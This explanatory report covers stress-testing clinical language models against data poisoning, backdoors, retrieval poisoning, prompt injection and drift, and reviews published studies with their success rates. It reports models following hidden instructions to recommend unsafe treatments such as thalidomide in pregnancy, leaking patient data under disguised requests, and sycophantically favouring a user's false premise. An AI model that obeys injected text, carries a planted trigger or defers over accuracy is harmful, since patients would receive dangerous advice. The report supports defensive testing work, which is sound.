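# Stress-Testing Clinical Language Models for Data Poisoning and Declining Performance

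## How clinical language models are built, and where they can be corrupted or decline

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. It is a clinical LLM when hospitals, clinicians or patients use it for medical work or advice, even if its developer built it for general use. Clinical LLMs summarise patient records, draft letters, answer questions about drugs and suggest treatments. Besides making ordinary mistakes, they can give wrong answers because somebody has tampered with the model or the documents it draws on, or because something has changed since the hospital last checked. A stress test makes conditions harder or more hostile to find where a system fails.

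These systems are already in wide use. Using survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year before. The most common use was drafting a clinical note from a recorded consultation (73%). About a third of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries, and a third used it to summarise charts for nurse handovers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said they had at least one AI application in their practice. Many also consult AI reference tools. Monthly users of one such tool, OpenEvidence, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, according to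 Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week. Since July 2026, US users have also been able to connect their medical records to it (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

### One record assistant, stage by stage

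Duke University's health system in North Carolina runs a medical-record assistant called Scout. A clinician opens a patient's chart, types a question, and gets a written answer that cites a note or result for each claim. Scout does not recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 completed tasks over 11 months. To cover every stage, this section uses a hypothetical assistant that is similar to Scout but also searches a library of drug references and has a model with extra training on clinical notes.

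The first stage in building a clinical language model is pretraining. A developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that text well. Anyone who can put text where the developer will collect it has some influence over the result. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Publishers may distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their contents. The hospital doesn't see any of this process, and receives only the finished model and whatever documentation the developer chooses to publish.

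The developer then trains the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. A medical vendor or the hospital itself may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset such as clinical notes. More people can reach the data at this stage, including many hospital staff. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all add records as part of their normal work, without access to the model's code. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an insider biases the model's medication advice by corrupting the feedback it learns from.

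Whether the hospital would notice depends on who fine-tuned the model. If its own staff did, they can keep the dataset and record which systems and dates the notes came from, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends. If a vendor did, the hospital knows only what the vendor discloses. A hospital that downloads an open model, often to keep patient data on its own machines, also has to trust whoever last modified the file.

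Next, engineers connect the model to a document store, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. A search component finds passages relevant to the question, software adds them to the model's input alongside the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. The model's weights do not change. Scout searches clinical notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes, and users can include records from other organisations. Every clinician who writes in the chart can therefore change what the model receives, and so can people at institutions that Duke does not run. In the imagined assistant, the editors of the drug library can too.

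The hospital can see this stage best, at least for documents it controls. It can log edits to them and restore earlier copies, but it knows little about how an imported letter was written. Scout's citations help a clinician trace a claim, since selecting one opens the source note or data point, but a citation can correctly link to a note that is false.

At deployment, the hospital chooses the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each question), the records the assistant can search, and the actions it may take. Duke's security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026 for leaks of patient data and for misuse, while clinical correctness was assessed separately. The security review led Duke to begin sending prompts and responses to a log that others could verify independently. Without such a log, a hospital is unlikely to be able to reconstruct a bad answer months later.

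Updates can also change a system after deployment, as when a model provider replaces the model behind a service or a record vendor changes the search. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes an illustrative case in which a vendor's update alters performance for some groups of patients and the hospital does not detect it in time. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises institutions to keep their own record of the deployed version, and *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* recommends version control that lets staff reverse a change.

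The hospital's own team can also change a model's answers by limiting which records it searches. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's whole history in favor of a two-year window. Searching the whole record had cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window, so cost is one good reason to narrow the search. But the same model may answer differently after such a change because it no longer receives notes more than two years old.

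For most hospitals, other companies control the early stages and many of the updates. Richwine and colleagues analysed a survey in which 85% of hospitals using generative AI had models from third-party developers, 61% had models from their record vendor and 29% had developed some themselves (a hospital could give more than one answer). Hospitals also share suppliers, and Abtahi and colleagues project that a poisoned model from one vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

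### Several routes to one wrong answer

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and a doctor asks the assistant whether it is safe to add trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. The assistant should warn the doctor and suggest a different antibiotic or close monitoring of the patient's clotting. The wrong answer would be that the drugs have no important interaction.

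Data poisoning, which means planting false or malicious material in a model's training data, could produce this error. An attacker might publish many pages claiming that the two drugs are safe together, and the claim would end up in the model's weights. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a small number of planted items, 100 to 500, can be enough. Simple poisoning like this tends to make the model give the wrong answer to everyone who asks about the pair, in every hospital that uses it. Affecting so many users makes the poisoning dangerous, but it also gives testers a fair chance of finding it, provided they ask about warfarin and this antibiotic.

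A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a patient's chart. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer, or edits the weights directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. A doctor who asks about warfarin then gets the correct warning unless the chart contains the phrase, in which case the model gives false reassurance. A tester could ask the same question a thousand times without the phrase and never see the wrong answer.

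Attackers usually want a rare trigger, since a common one would cause errors that users notice. But a more common trigger could also go unnoticed. Abtahi and colleagues consider models that fail for patients of a particular demographic group, where the errors could be mistaken for an existing disparity in care. Goh and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove an inherited backdoor.

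In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants false material in the documents that the system looks up when it answers, without changing the model itself. If somebody alters the warfarin entry in the drug library, the search component fetches the altered entry and the model repeats the error. The error reaches anyone whose question brings up that entry, and it should stop once staff restore the entry and clear any stored copies.

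Prompt injection also works through text that the model reads, but the text contains hostile instructions, which the model follows. An imported discharge letter might carry a hidden instruction to leave out warnings about drug interactions. The doctor would then get no warning, even though the drug library is correct and the model has the right facts. The attack is possible because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, with no firm barrier between them. They call it direct injection when the user supplies the instruction and indirect injection when a third party hides it in outside material. The user is often the victim of indirect injection.

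Drift is a change over time in inputs, medical knowledge or the model that can alter performance, and it can occur without an attacker. Suppose the pharmacy system starts recording warfarin under a new code and the search component fails to recognise it. The model receives a medication list without warfarin, so it reports that it finds no interaction. It could also miss an interaction after a vendor's update, or because researchers discovered the interaction after the model's training ended.

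All of these look alike on the doctor's screen. Telling them apart takes further tests, and the possible tests depend on what the tester can access.

### What a tester can reach

In black-box testing, the tester can only question the system and read its answers. The tester can ask the warfarin question in many forms, add it to invented patient charts, or repeat it after each update. This works well for detecting plain poisoning and drift, provided that the questions cover the affected drugs. It is weak against backdoors because the tester has to guess the trigger.

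A tester with access to the document store can ask the same question with the drug library connected and again with it disconnected. If the wrong answer disappears when one document is removed, that document is a likely source. If it persists when nothing is retrieved, the fault is more likely in the weights or the system prompt. The disconnected test is worth running even when the assistant appears to work correctly, because copying right answers from the library may mask a fault in the weights. Testers do this on a separate copy, away from real patients.

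A tester with access to the weights and full knowledge of the system can do white-box testing. The tester can check that the model file matches the one its developer published and can examine the model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues list such examination among proposed approaches, so it is not yet a settled method. The weights also do not come with the training data, so a tester with the complete model may still be unable to find the page from which it learned a falsehood.

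A hospital that rents its model through a vendor's service, as Duke does, typically controls the documents and logs but has no access to the weights. A hospital that runs an open model also has the weights. Either way, an attacker may have had access that the tester lacks, so a clean result from outside testing does not rule out corruption.

### Attack success rate

Testers usually sum up an attack in one number, the attack success rate. It is the share of attempts in which the attack produces the intended wrong output:

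attack success rate = attempts that give the intended wrong output ÷ all attempts

An attack's success rate means little without a control test in which there is no attack. Suppose a tester plants a false document, asks the warfarin question 200 times, and gets the false reassurance 30 times, a rate of 15%. If the same system gives that reassurance 24 times in 200 without the false document, it already makes this error 12% of the time. The difference is three percentage points, which chance alone could explain with samples this small. If the control had produced no such errors, the attack would account for nearly all of the 15%.

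The right control depends on the attack. For retrieval poisoning, it is the same document store without the planted document. A backdoor test needs two controls, the suspect model without the trigger and a clean model with it, because an odd phrase might confuse any model. For data poisoning, the ideal control is a second model trained the same way on clean data, which researchers can build but a hospital almost never can.

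The number of attempts matters because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and some testers count an attack as successful if any one of several tries works. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 50 independent tries about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so reports of "2%" and "64%" could describe the same weakness. The single-try rate most directly measures the harm from a document planted in the store. If 1,000 doctors' questions retrieve it, about 20 will get the wrong answer. The rate over many tries is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying until something works. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

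Small tests are also poor evidence of safety. If none of 30 independent attempts succeeds, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes around 300 attempts without a success.

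## Testing with altered questions and hidden instructions

The simplest stress tests change only the text that the model receives, without altering the model or its documents. A hospital can run these black-box tests even on a model it rents. The change may be a perturbation or a prompt injection. A perturbation is a change to a test question that should either leave the medically correct answer the same or alter it in a known way. In both cases, the tester compares the model's answers with and without the change, and most of the work goes into making that comparison fair.

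### How to run an input test

The testers first choose clinical cases, which should resemble the questions doctors or patients will ask the system. Multiple-choice exam questions are convenient because they come with an answer key, but a doctor asking about warfarin doesn't list possible answers. Physicians can write more realistic cases, though other physicians then have to check the expected answers.

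Clinicians next grade how much harm a wrong answer could do, ideally before they see what the model wrote. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), five board-certified clinicians graded the cases by consensus, considering the likely consequences, whether they were reversible, and whether regulators warned against the treatment. They rated the harm of recommending ginseng for diabetes as moderate, because it could delay proper care, and the harm of recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman as extremely high.

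A good average can hide a dangerous answer when answers aren't graded for harm. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues gave eleven models the same 690 scenarios and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had nearly the same average, 0.973 and 0.979, but GPT-5 never scored below 0.53, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero at least once. Feier and colleagues, who work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, argue that the worst scores indicate clinical risk better than the mean does. That seems right, but a minimum can rest on one answer out of 690, so a tester should rerun that case before giving it much weight.

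Models also make harmful mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a benchmark called NOHARM, for which 29 physicians set the standard on 100 clinical cases. GPT-5.5, the best model, gave answers with the potential for severe harm 8.9% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst, did so 24.5% of the time. An attack test on either model has to measure how much the attack raises that model's rate.

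To tell whether an alteration changed a model's answer, the tester needs a matched control, which is the same case without the alteration. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and repeated each with 32 patient profiles, keeping the clinical details identical. The models occasionally changed their triage or treatment advice, probably because of the patient's background.

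The control also has to match the attack in its wording and in who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, includes questions about binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended the drug in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. A tester who asked the open question as a clinician in the control and as a patient in the attack could therefore find a difference of 74 percentage points even if the attack had no effect.

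The tester then applies the change, has a physician confirm that the altered case still has the expected answer, and grades the model's response. Finally, the tester repeats each case. Repeats show how consistently the model answers that case but little about how it handles other cases, so 12 cases run nine times each are weaker evidence than 108 different cases.

### Fixed tests and tests that adapt

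Feier and colleagues used a fixed set of scenarios. Because every model faces the same questions, a tester can compare two products, or one product before and after an update, and know that the questions did not cause any difference in scores. The weakness is that published questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to score well on them.

In an adaptive test, an attacking program chooses each change based on the model's previous answer. The model cannot have memorised the questions, because they are created during the test, and with enough attempts the program finds failures that a fixed list would miss. But the test differs from model to model, and the result depends on how capable the attacking program is and how many attempts it gets. If the tester upgrades the program, the clinical model's score may get worse even though the model hasn't changed.

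A hospital checking for decline after an update is therefore better off using a fixed, private test set. Adaptive testing is better for finding what to include in that set.

### The DAS study

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built an adaptive test called DAS, for "Dynamic, Automatic, and Systematic". They ran it on 15 models, plus a sixteenth, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025), in the exam-question test only. The dated versions were:

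- OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024), o3 and o4-mini (both April 2025)
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) and Sonnet 4 (May 2025)
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025 preview) and 2.5 Pro (June 2025 preview)
- DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)

The others were Gemma 3, MedGemma, HuatuoGPT-o1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout, all of which anyone can download. Developers have since released newer models, and the results below apply only to these versions.

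The exam questions came from MedQA, a widely used set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models' median score on the original questions was 86%. Pan and colleagues then told the models that more than one option could be correct, which lowered the median to 80%. They kept this instruction in all later tests. They sampled 100 of the questions that each model had answered correctly and let an attacking program built on o3 alter them in six ways. The program had up to five rounds per question and stopped at the first wrong answer. Each round started again from the original question, and later rounds combined several changes.

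It overturned a median of 94% of the initially correct answers. The paper also calls this figure a mean in one place, but the separate rates for proprietary models (86.7%) and open ones (98%) fit a median better. The most resistant model, o4-mini, still failed on 69% of its questions. Chance variation between runs does not explain the failures. When Pan and colleagues repeated the procedure three times on three models, o3 averaged 77.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the other two varied no more than that.

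Repeated attempts account for part of the 94%. Five independent rounds, each with a 43% chance of success, would produce the same figure (1 − 0.57⁵), although the real rounds were not independent because the program learned from its failures. The instruction about multiple correct options also makes the result harder to interpret. That instruction alone cut the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by more than 35%, and the questions had been selected using the original wording, so some of those models' failures may have been caused by the instruction alone rather than by the six changes.

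What the 94% means for patients depends mostly on whether the altered question still poses the same medical problem.

| Change | Correct answer afterwards | Same medical task? | Altered questions that physicians judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative distraction: adds an irrelevant remark | Unchanged | Yes | Treated as about 100% |
| Cognitive bait: adds sentences favouring a wrong answer | Unchanged | Yes, if the additions are not real evidence | 92% (in the open-ended test) |
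| Choice expansion: offers eight or nine options | Unchanged | Mostly, but a new option may also be defensible | 86% |
| Physiological impossibility: inserts an impossible measurement | A new option stating that the text contains an error | No, the model must spot an error | 97% |
| Answer negation: removes the correct option | "None of the options are correct" | Partly, since the model must now reject every option | Treated as about 100% |
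| Question inversion: asks which options are not right | All the other options | No | 96% |

By Pan and colleagues' own descriptions, distraction, bait and expansion leave the correct answer unchanged, although the paper says all six changes alter it. Distraction and bait are the most informative of the six for a hospital, because charts are full of irrelevant remarks, and doctors and patients often arrive with a wrong diagnosis in mind. But a distraction can also suggest an answer. One mentions a relative's lucky number, which is also the number in the name of one of the options.

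An impossible measurement is realistic too, since people misplace decimal points, but the test's format is unrealistic. It adds an option saying that the text contains an error and tells the model to choose only that option if it applies. Real charts don't offer such an option, and a model that overlooks an absurd kidney result fails the test even if it identifies the patient's disease.

Question inversion was the most effective single change, with an average success rate of 60%. It is also one of the changes least like clinical work. The model has to list every option that isn't the answer, and an incomplete list counts as wrong. In one published failure, Claude Sonnet 4 chose an option that belonged in the list but left out the rest. Pan and colleagues accept that such questions are implausible in practice, but argue that a model that fails them has memorised associations rather than understood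 the medicine. That may be true of some failures, but a model can also identify the right treatment and fail to follow an awkward instruction. The 94% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a doctor would get a bad answer.

#### Open-ended questions

The second robustness test comes closer to such an estimate. HealthBench is a set of open-ended health questions with marking criteria written by physicians, such as referring a patient to the emergency department. Pan and colleagues used 192 cases, after two physicians had removed criteria that concerned style or lacked a clear pass or fail. Even before any attack, the highest score was only 42%, achieved by o3.

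The attacking program picked a criterion that a model had met and rewrote the user's message to make the model fail it, using distraction, bait or an impossible value. With only one try per case, it succeeded 76% of the time on average across the six best models, and the differences between the models were small enough to be due to chance.

Allowing the attack one try is a stricter test than allowing it five, and none of these changes depends on multiple-choice wording. But the program selected its target, and free-text answers vary in what they mention, so a tester would need to know how often the same criteria fail after harmless rewording before attributing all of the 76% to the attack.

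#### Privacy, bias and hallucination

The privacy test used 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaking US or European privacy rules, such as a request to disclose a patient's details to somebody with no right to them. The models failed on 86% of the plain requests, and an explicit instruction to follow privacy law reduced this to 67%. Pan and colleagues then tested disguised requests on the models that had responded best to the instruction. The most effective disguise was a superficial reminder about confidentiality, which succeeded 49% of the time, apparently because it made the model treat the request as proper. With all the disguises combined, average leakage was 91%, and even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, failed 73% of the time. The result for plain requests is more worrying for a hospital, because a busy employee could make such a request without meaning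 any harm.

To test for bias, the team used 415 multiple-choice cases, 304 of them adapted from the patient-profile study described above. Each model answered every case five times, and its most common answer served as the reference. The attacking program then changed one aspect of the case, and the model answered five more times. The team counted any change in the most common answer as bias. Adding one sentence that appealed to authority, recent experience or similar pressures changed 81% of answers. Changes to the patient's identity, language and emotional tone each changed about 24%.

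The 81% figure needs careful interpretation because the test counts any shift, including one to a better answer. The cases deliberately leave out detail, so several answers may be reasonable, and a doctor might also give some weight to a senior colleague's opinion. Changing the patient's identity is a cleaner test, though a homeless patient may need a different discharge plan from someone with a home. The attacking program also picked the label most likely to change the answer, so 24% is not the average effect of a patient's identity.

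To test for hallucinations, Pan and colleagues put 131 fixed questions to the models and used an automated detector to look for false facts, invented references, unsafe advice and similar errors. The headline hallucination rate was 74%. All 131 questions came from a collection that had already produced errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every time, so the rate is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often they hallucinate in everyday use.

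### Checking the automated grader

Software can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing them with a key. Marking free text requires judgement, and in tests of this size another language model usually does it. The tester then has to show that this grader agrees with clinicians.

For HealthBench, two physicians independently marked 197 items and a third settled their disagreements. The automated grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians' final marks on 189 items (95.9%). For privacy, two physicians reviewed 200 responses, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 186 (93%).

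Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If 86% of responses are violations, as they were for the plain requests, a grader that marks everything as a violation will be right 86% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In their discussion, Pan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.952 on privacy as evidence for the automated grader, but their methods section shows that this is the agreement between the two physicians. It shows that people can do the marking task consistently, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-4o does it.

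Replacing the OpenAI graders with Claude models made little difference for privacy (a kappa of 0.905 between the two) or HealthBench (0.844). Hallucination was much harder to grade. The detector built on OpenAI models had a kappa of 0.638 with the physicians' labels, while a Claude version had only 0.369.

A grader's mistakes also change the headline rate. The detector flagged 62.6% of answers from nine proprietary models and 72.5% from six open ones, which works out at about 67% overall rather than the reported 74%. The likely explanation is a statistical correction that Pan and colleagues describe. The detector caught 83.2% of known bad answers and, judging from its overall accuracy, wrongly flagged about 19.4% of good ones. Correcting for both errors gives

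estimated true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.666 − 0.194) ÷ (0.832 − 0.194) ≈ 0.74

The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the ones used to check it.

An automated grader can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable on the most dangerous cases. Feier and colleagues used GPT-5 as the first grader, although it was one of the models under test, and had people review 760 responses, about a tenth of the total. Most corrections concerned dangerous situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 gave too much credit to answers that sounded empathetic but left out a necessary safety step. It is sensible for clinicians to grade every high-harm case themselves, along with a random sample of the rest.

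### Hidden instructions

Lee and colleagues tested whether a hidden instruction could make a model recommend an unsafe treatment. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three small, inexpensive models whose training data ended between August 2023 and June 2024. In each of 12 scenarios, a simulated patient discussed a problem with the model for six turns. Software injected the instruction into the patient's message at turn three. The attack succeeded if the model gave an unsafe recommendation at turn four.

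In the moderate- and high-harm scenarios, the injected text used the patient's own circumstances to make the recommendation sound plausible. In the extremely high-harm scenarios, it cited invented research or guidelines attributed to reputable sources. Because the method changed along with the harm level, the experiment cannot show which method works better.

Each model went through each scenario three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The attacks succeeded 102 times, or 94.4%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their attacked conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. The paper gives two totals for unsafe recommendations in the controls, four and one, but on either count the injection accounts for nearly all of the unsafe recommendations in the attacked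 conversations. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model was still giving the unsafe recommendation at turn six.

The breakdown by harm level contains an error. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 extremely high-harm trials and 42 of 45 high-harm trials, but their scenario table lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones. At nine trials per scenario, that makes 45 and 36 trials, so the two labels appear to have been swapped. The failed attacks confirm this, since Claude 3 Haiku resisted three times in the extremely high-harm thalidomide scenario and three times in high-harm scenarios about coughs. The correct figures are 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm, so the abstract's figure of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios is slightly too low. The error hardly affects the conclusion, but a buyer comparing products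 by harm level should check the figures this way.

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on three stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five of their attacked conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the 15 controls produced the recommendation. Claude 3 Haiku had refused in the same scenario, but the attack on the stronger models was different because the instruction arrived in the patient's first message. The result shows that the stronger models were vulnerable, but not that they were more vulnerable than the small ones.

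The later experiment simulates an attack in which malicious code in the patient's web browser, for instance in an extension, alters messages before they reach the model. An attacker with that much control could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The injected text also arrived as part of the user's own message, and models are generally supposed to follow the user's instructions. Instructions in an imported discharge letter and false documents in a search index reach the model by different routes, so each needs its own test.

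Instructions can also be hidden in images. A model that accepts scans can read any text in them, including text too small or faint for a radiologist to notice. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature Communications* study by Clusmann and colleagues, which found that prompt injection increased diagnostic errors in models that interpret cancer images. DAS used only text, so even a perfect result on it would not show that a system can resist instructions hidden in scans. The control for an image test is the same image without the hidden text.

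Sometimes users themselves try to misuse the model. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues used 90 prompts in late November 2025 to try to elicit health disinformation from six consumer chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude produced none, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable to prompts with a disguised purpose. A buyer therefore cannot assume that one product's result applies to another, even if both are on the market in the same week.

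### False claims and advertisements

Text can also mislead a model without instructing it to do anything. In a study published in February 2026, researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one false recommendation into each, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One was a home remedy for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The team also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios written by physicians, according to AARC's *Don’t Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (2026).

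The models often passed the falsehoods on, but published accounts differ on the number of models. Mount Sinai, which led the work, refers to nine leading models in *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Intelligibberish, an anonymous website, refers to 20 in *AI Models Accept Medical Misinformation 32% of the Time, Study Finds* (2026). That post is also the source of the 32% figure, which is best treated as approximate.

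Tests like this have to specify what the model should do with the false claim. A model asked to summarise a discharge note should report what the note recommends, even if the recommendation is odd, and ideally flag the problem. If asked how to treat the patient, it should reject the claim. A grader that counts every repetition of the claim as acceptance will mark some faithful summaries as failures.

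Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* describes an August 2025 study in which researchers slipped made-up terms into patient scenarios. Models responded with detailed accounts of diseases and treatments that did not exist. A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors. A hospital could try putting such a warning in its system prompt, then check that it doesn't also make the model reject correct information.

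Models may also go along with a false premise because the user seems to want them to, a tendency called sycophancy. Mass General Brigham's *large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a test of three GPT and two Llama models with simple questions about drug safety. The researchers concluded that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness ahead of critical thinking. A tester can check for sycophancy by asking the warfarin question neutrally, then again as a doctor who is already sure the antibiotic is safe.

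The most careful comparison of this kind is "Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence: a controlled study", which Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, and kept the patient and treatment options the same (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

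Jeannot (2026), a Swiss physician who describes the paper in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, adds that the models were February 2026 versions and that results differed widely between companies. The advertisement made all three Gemini models choose the drug more often, by over 20 percentage points, and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18 points. It had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% to 100% of choices.

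The advertisement described a product but never asked the model to recommend it, so this is not prompt injection. It mostly shifted the models' choices between acceptable treatments and did not clearly push them towards unsuitable drugs, so a test that marks answers only as right or wrong would have missed most of the effect. Users would also find it hard to notice, since only 29.9% of the models' free-text explanations mentioned the advertisement. Jeannot notes that the researchers did not test specialised medical tools and asked only one question per conversation. They also did not measure whether the answers changed any prescriptions.

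The control without the advertisement may not be neutral either. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on a study in which five models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient, and their choices often departed from real prescribing patterns. If past marketing has shaped the model, the 12.6-point difference measures only the effect of one more advertisement, and the total influence of marketing could be larger.

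Users may be able to remove some of the sponsorship effect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which covers sponsored recommendations in general rather than medical advice, a short request from the user eliminated the effect in all 12 models tested, but this remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. A hospital relying on such a request should repeat the advertisement test with the request added, using its own cases and the drugs its clinicians prescribe.

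## Testing how poisoned training data changes a medical model

False training data changes a model's weights, unlike altered questions or hidden instructions. The most direct way to measure the effect is to train one copy of a model on clean data and another on the same data with false material mixed in, then compare the two. Hospitals have to rely on published experiments, most of which used smaller or older models than the ones they would buy.

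### Matched models

Researchers choose a target, such as vaccines, and produce false text about it. They train one model with this text in its training data and one without it, using the same settings and number of steps, then ask both the same questions. The answers about vaccines show whether the attack worked, and the answers about other medical topics show whether the damage spread. Researchers also test both models on the standard benchmarks that developers and buyers rely on, because a poisoned model that passes them could reach patients.

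The clean model needs as much extra training as the poisoned one, because any extra training can change a model's scores. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on text that included a false claim about the spleen. Its score on MMLU, an exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, fell by 8.0 percentage points. A control model trained on the same text with the correct fact lost only 0.2 points less. A tester who compared the poisoned model only with the original would have wrongly blamed the false claim for nearly all of the loss.

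### False articles in pretraining data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known medical experiment of this kind, reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text that combines research papers, web pages, books and forum posts. They first sorted its parts by how easily an outsider could add unchecked material, classing biomedical papers as stable and web crawls and question-and-answer sites as vulnerable. Most of the medical terms came from the papers, but a significant share came from the web.

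Alber and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write articles that contradicted accepted medical practice. The articles averaged 600 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The attacks covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, with a separate set of experiments on vaccines. In the first series, the team trained one clean model and six poisoned ones on 31.4 billion tokens. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters, or weights. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens and tried much lower levels of poisoning, down to 0.001%.

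These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they could not answer a doctor's question as a chatbot would. The researchers gave them a few words about a disease, drug or procedure and let them continue the text. Reviewers then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each could harm a patient. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written each passage.

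The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, about medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. A tester who asks only about the suspected topic could therefore underestimate the damage.

When vaccine misinformation made up 0.001% of training tokens, the lowest level tested, harmful content increased by 4.8%. The sentence quoted from the paper in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. If the clean model wrote harmful text 10% of the time, an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise the rate to 14.8%, while a relative increase of 4.8% would raise it to about 10.5%. The team almost certainly meant percentage points, because they found the increase statistically significant after reviewing hundreds of passages, and reliably detecting a change from 10% to 10.5% would take tens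 of thousands.

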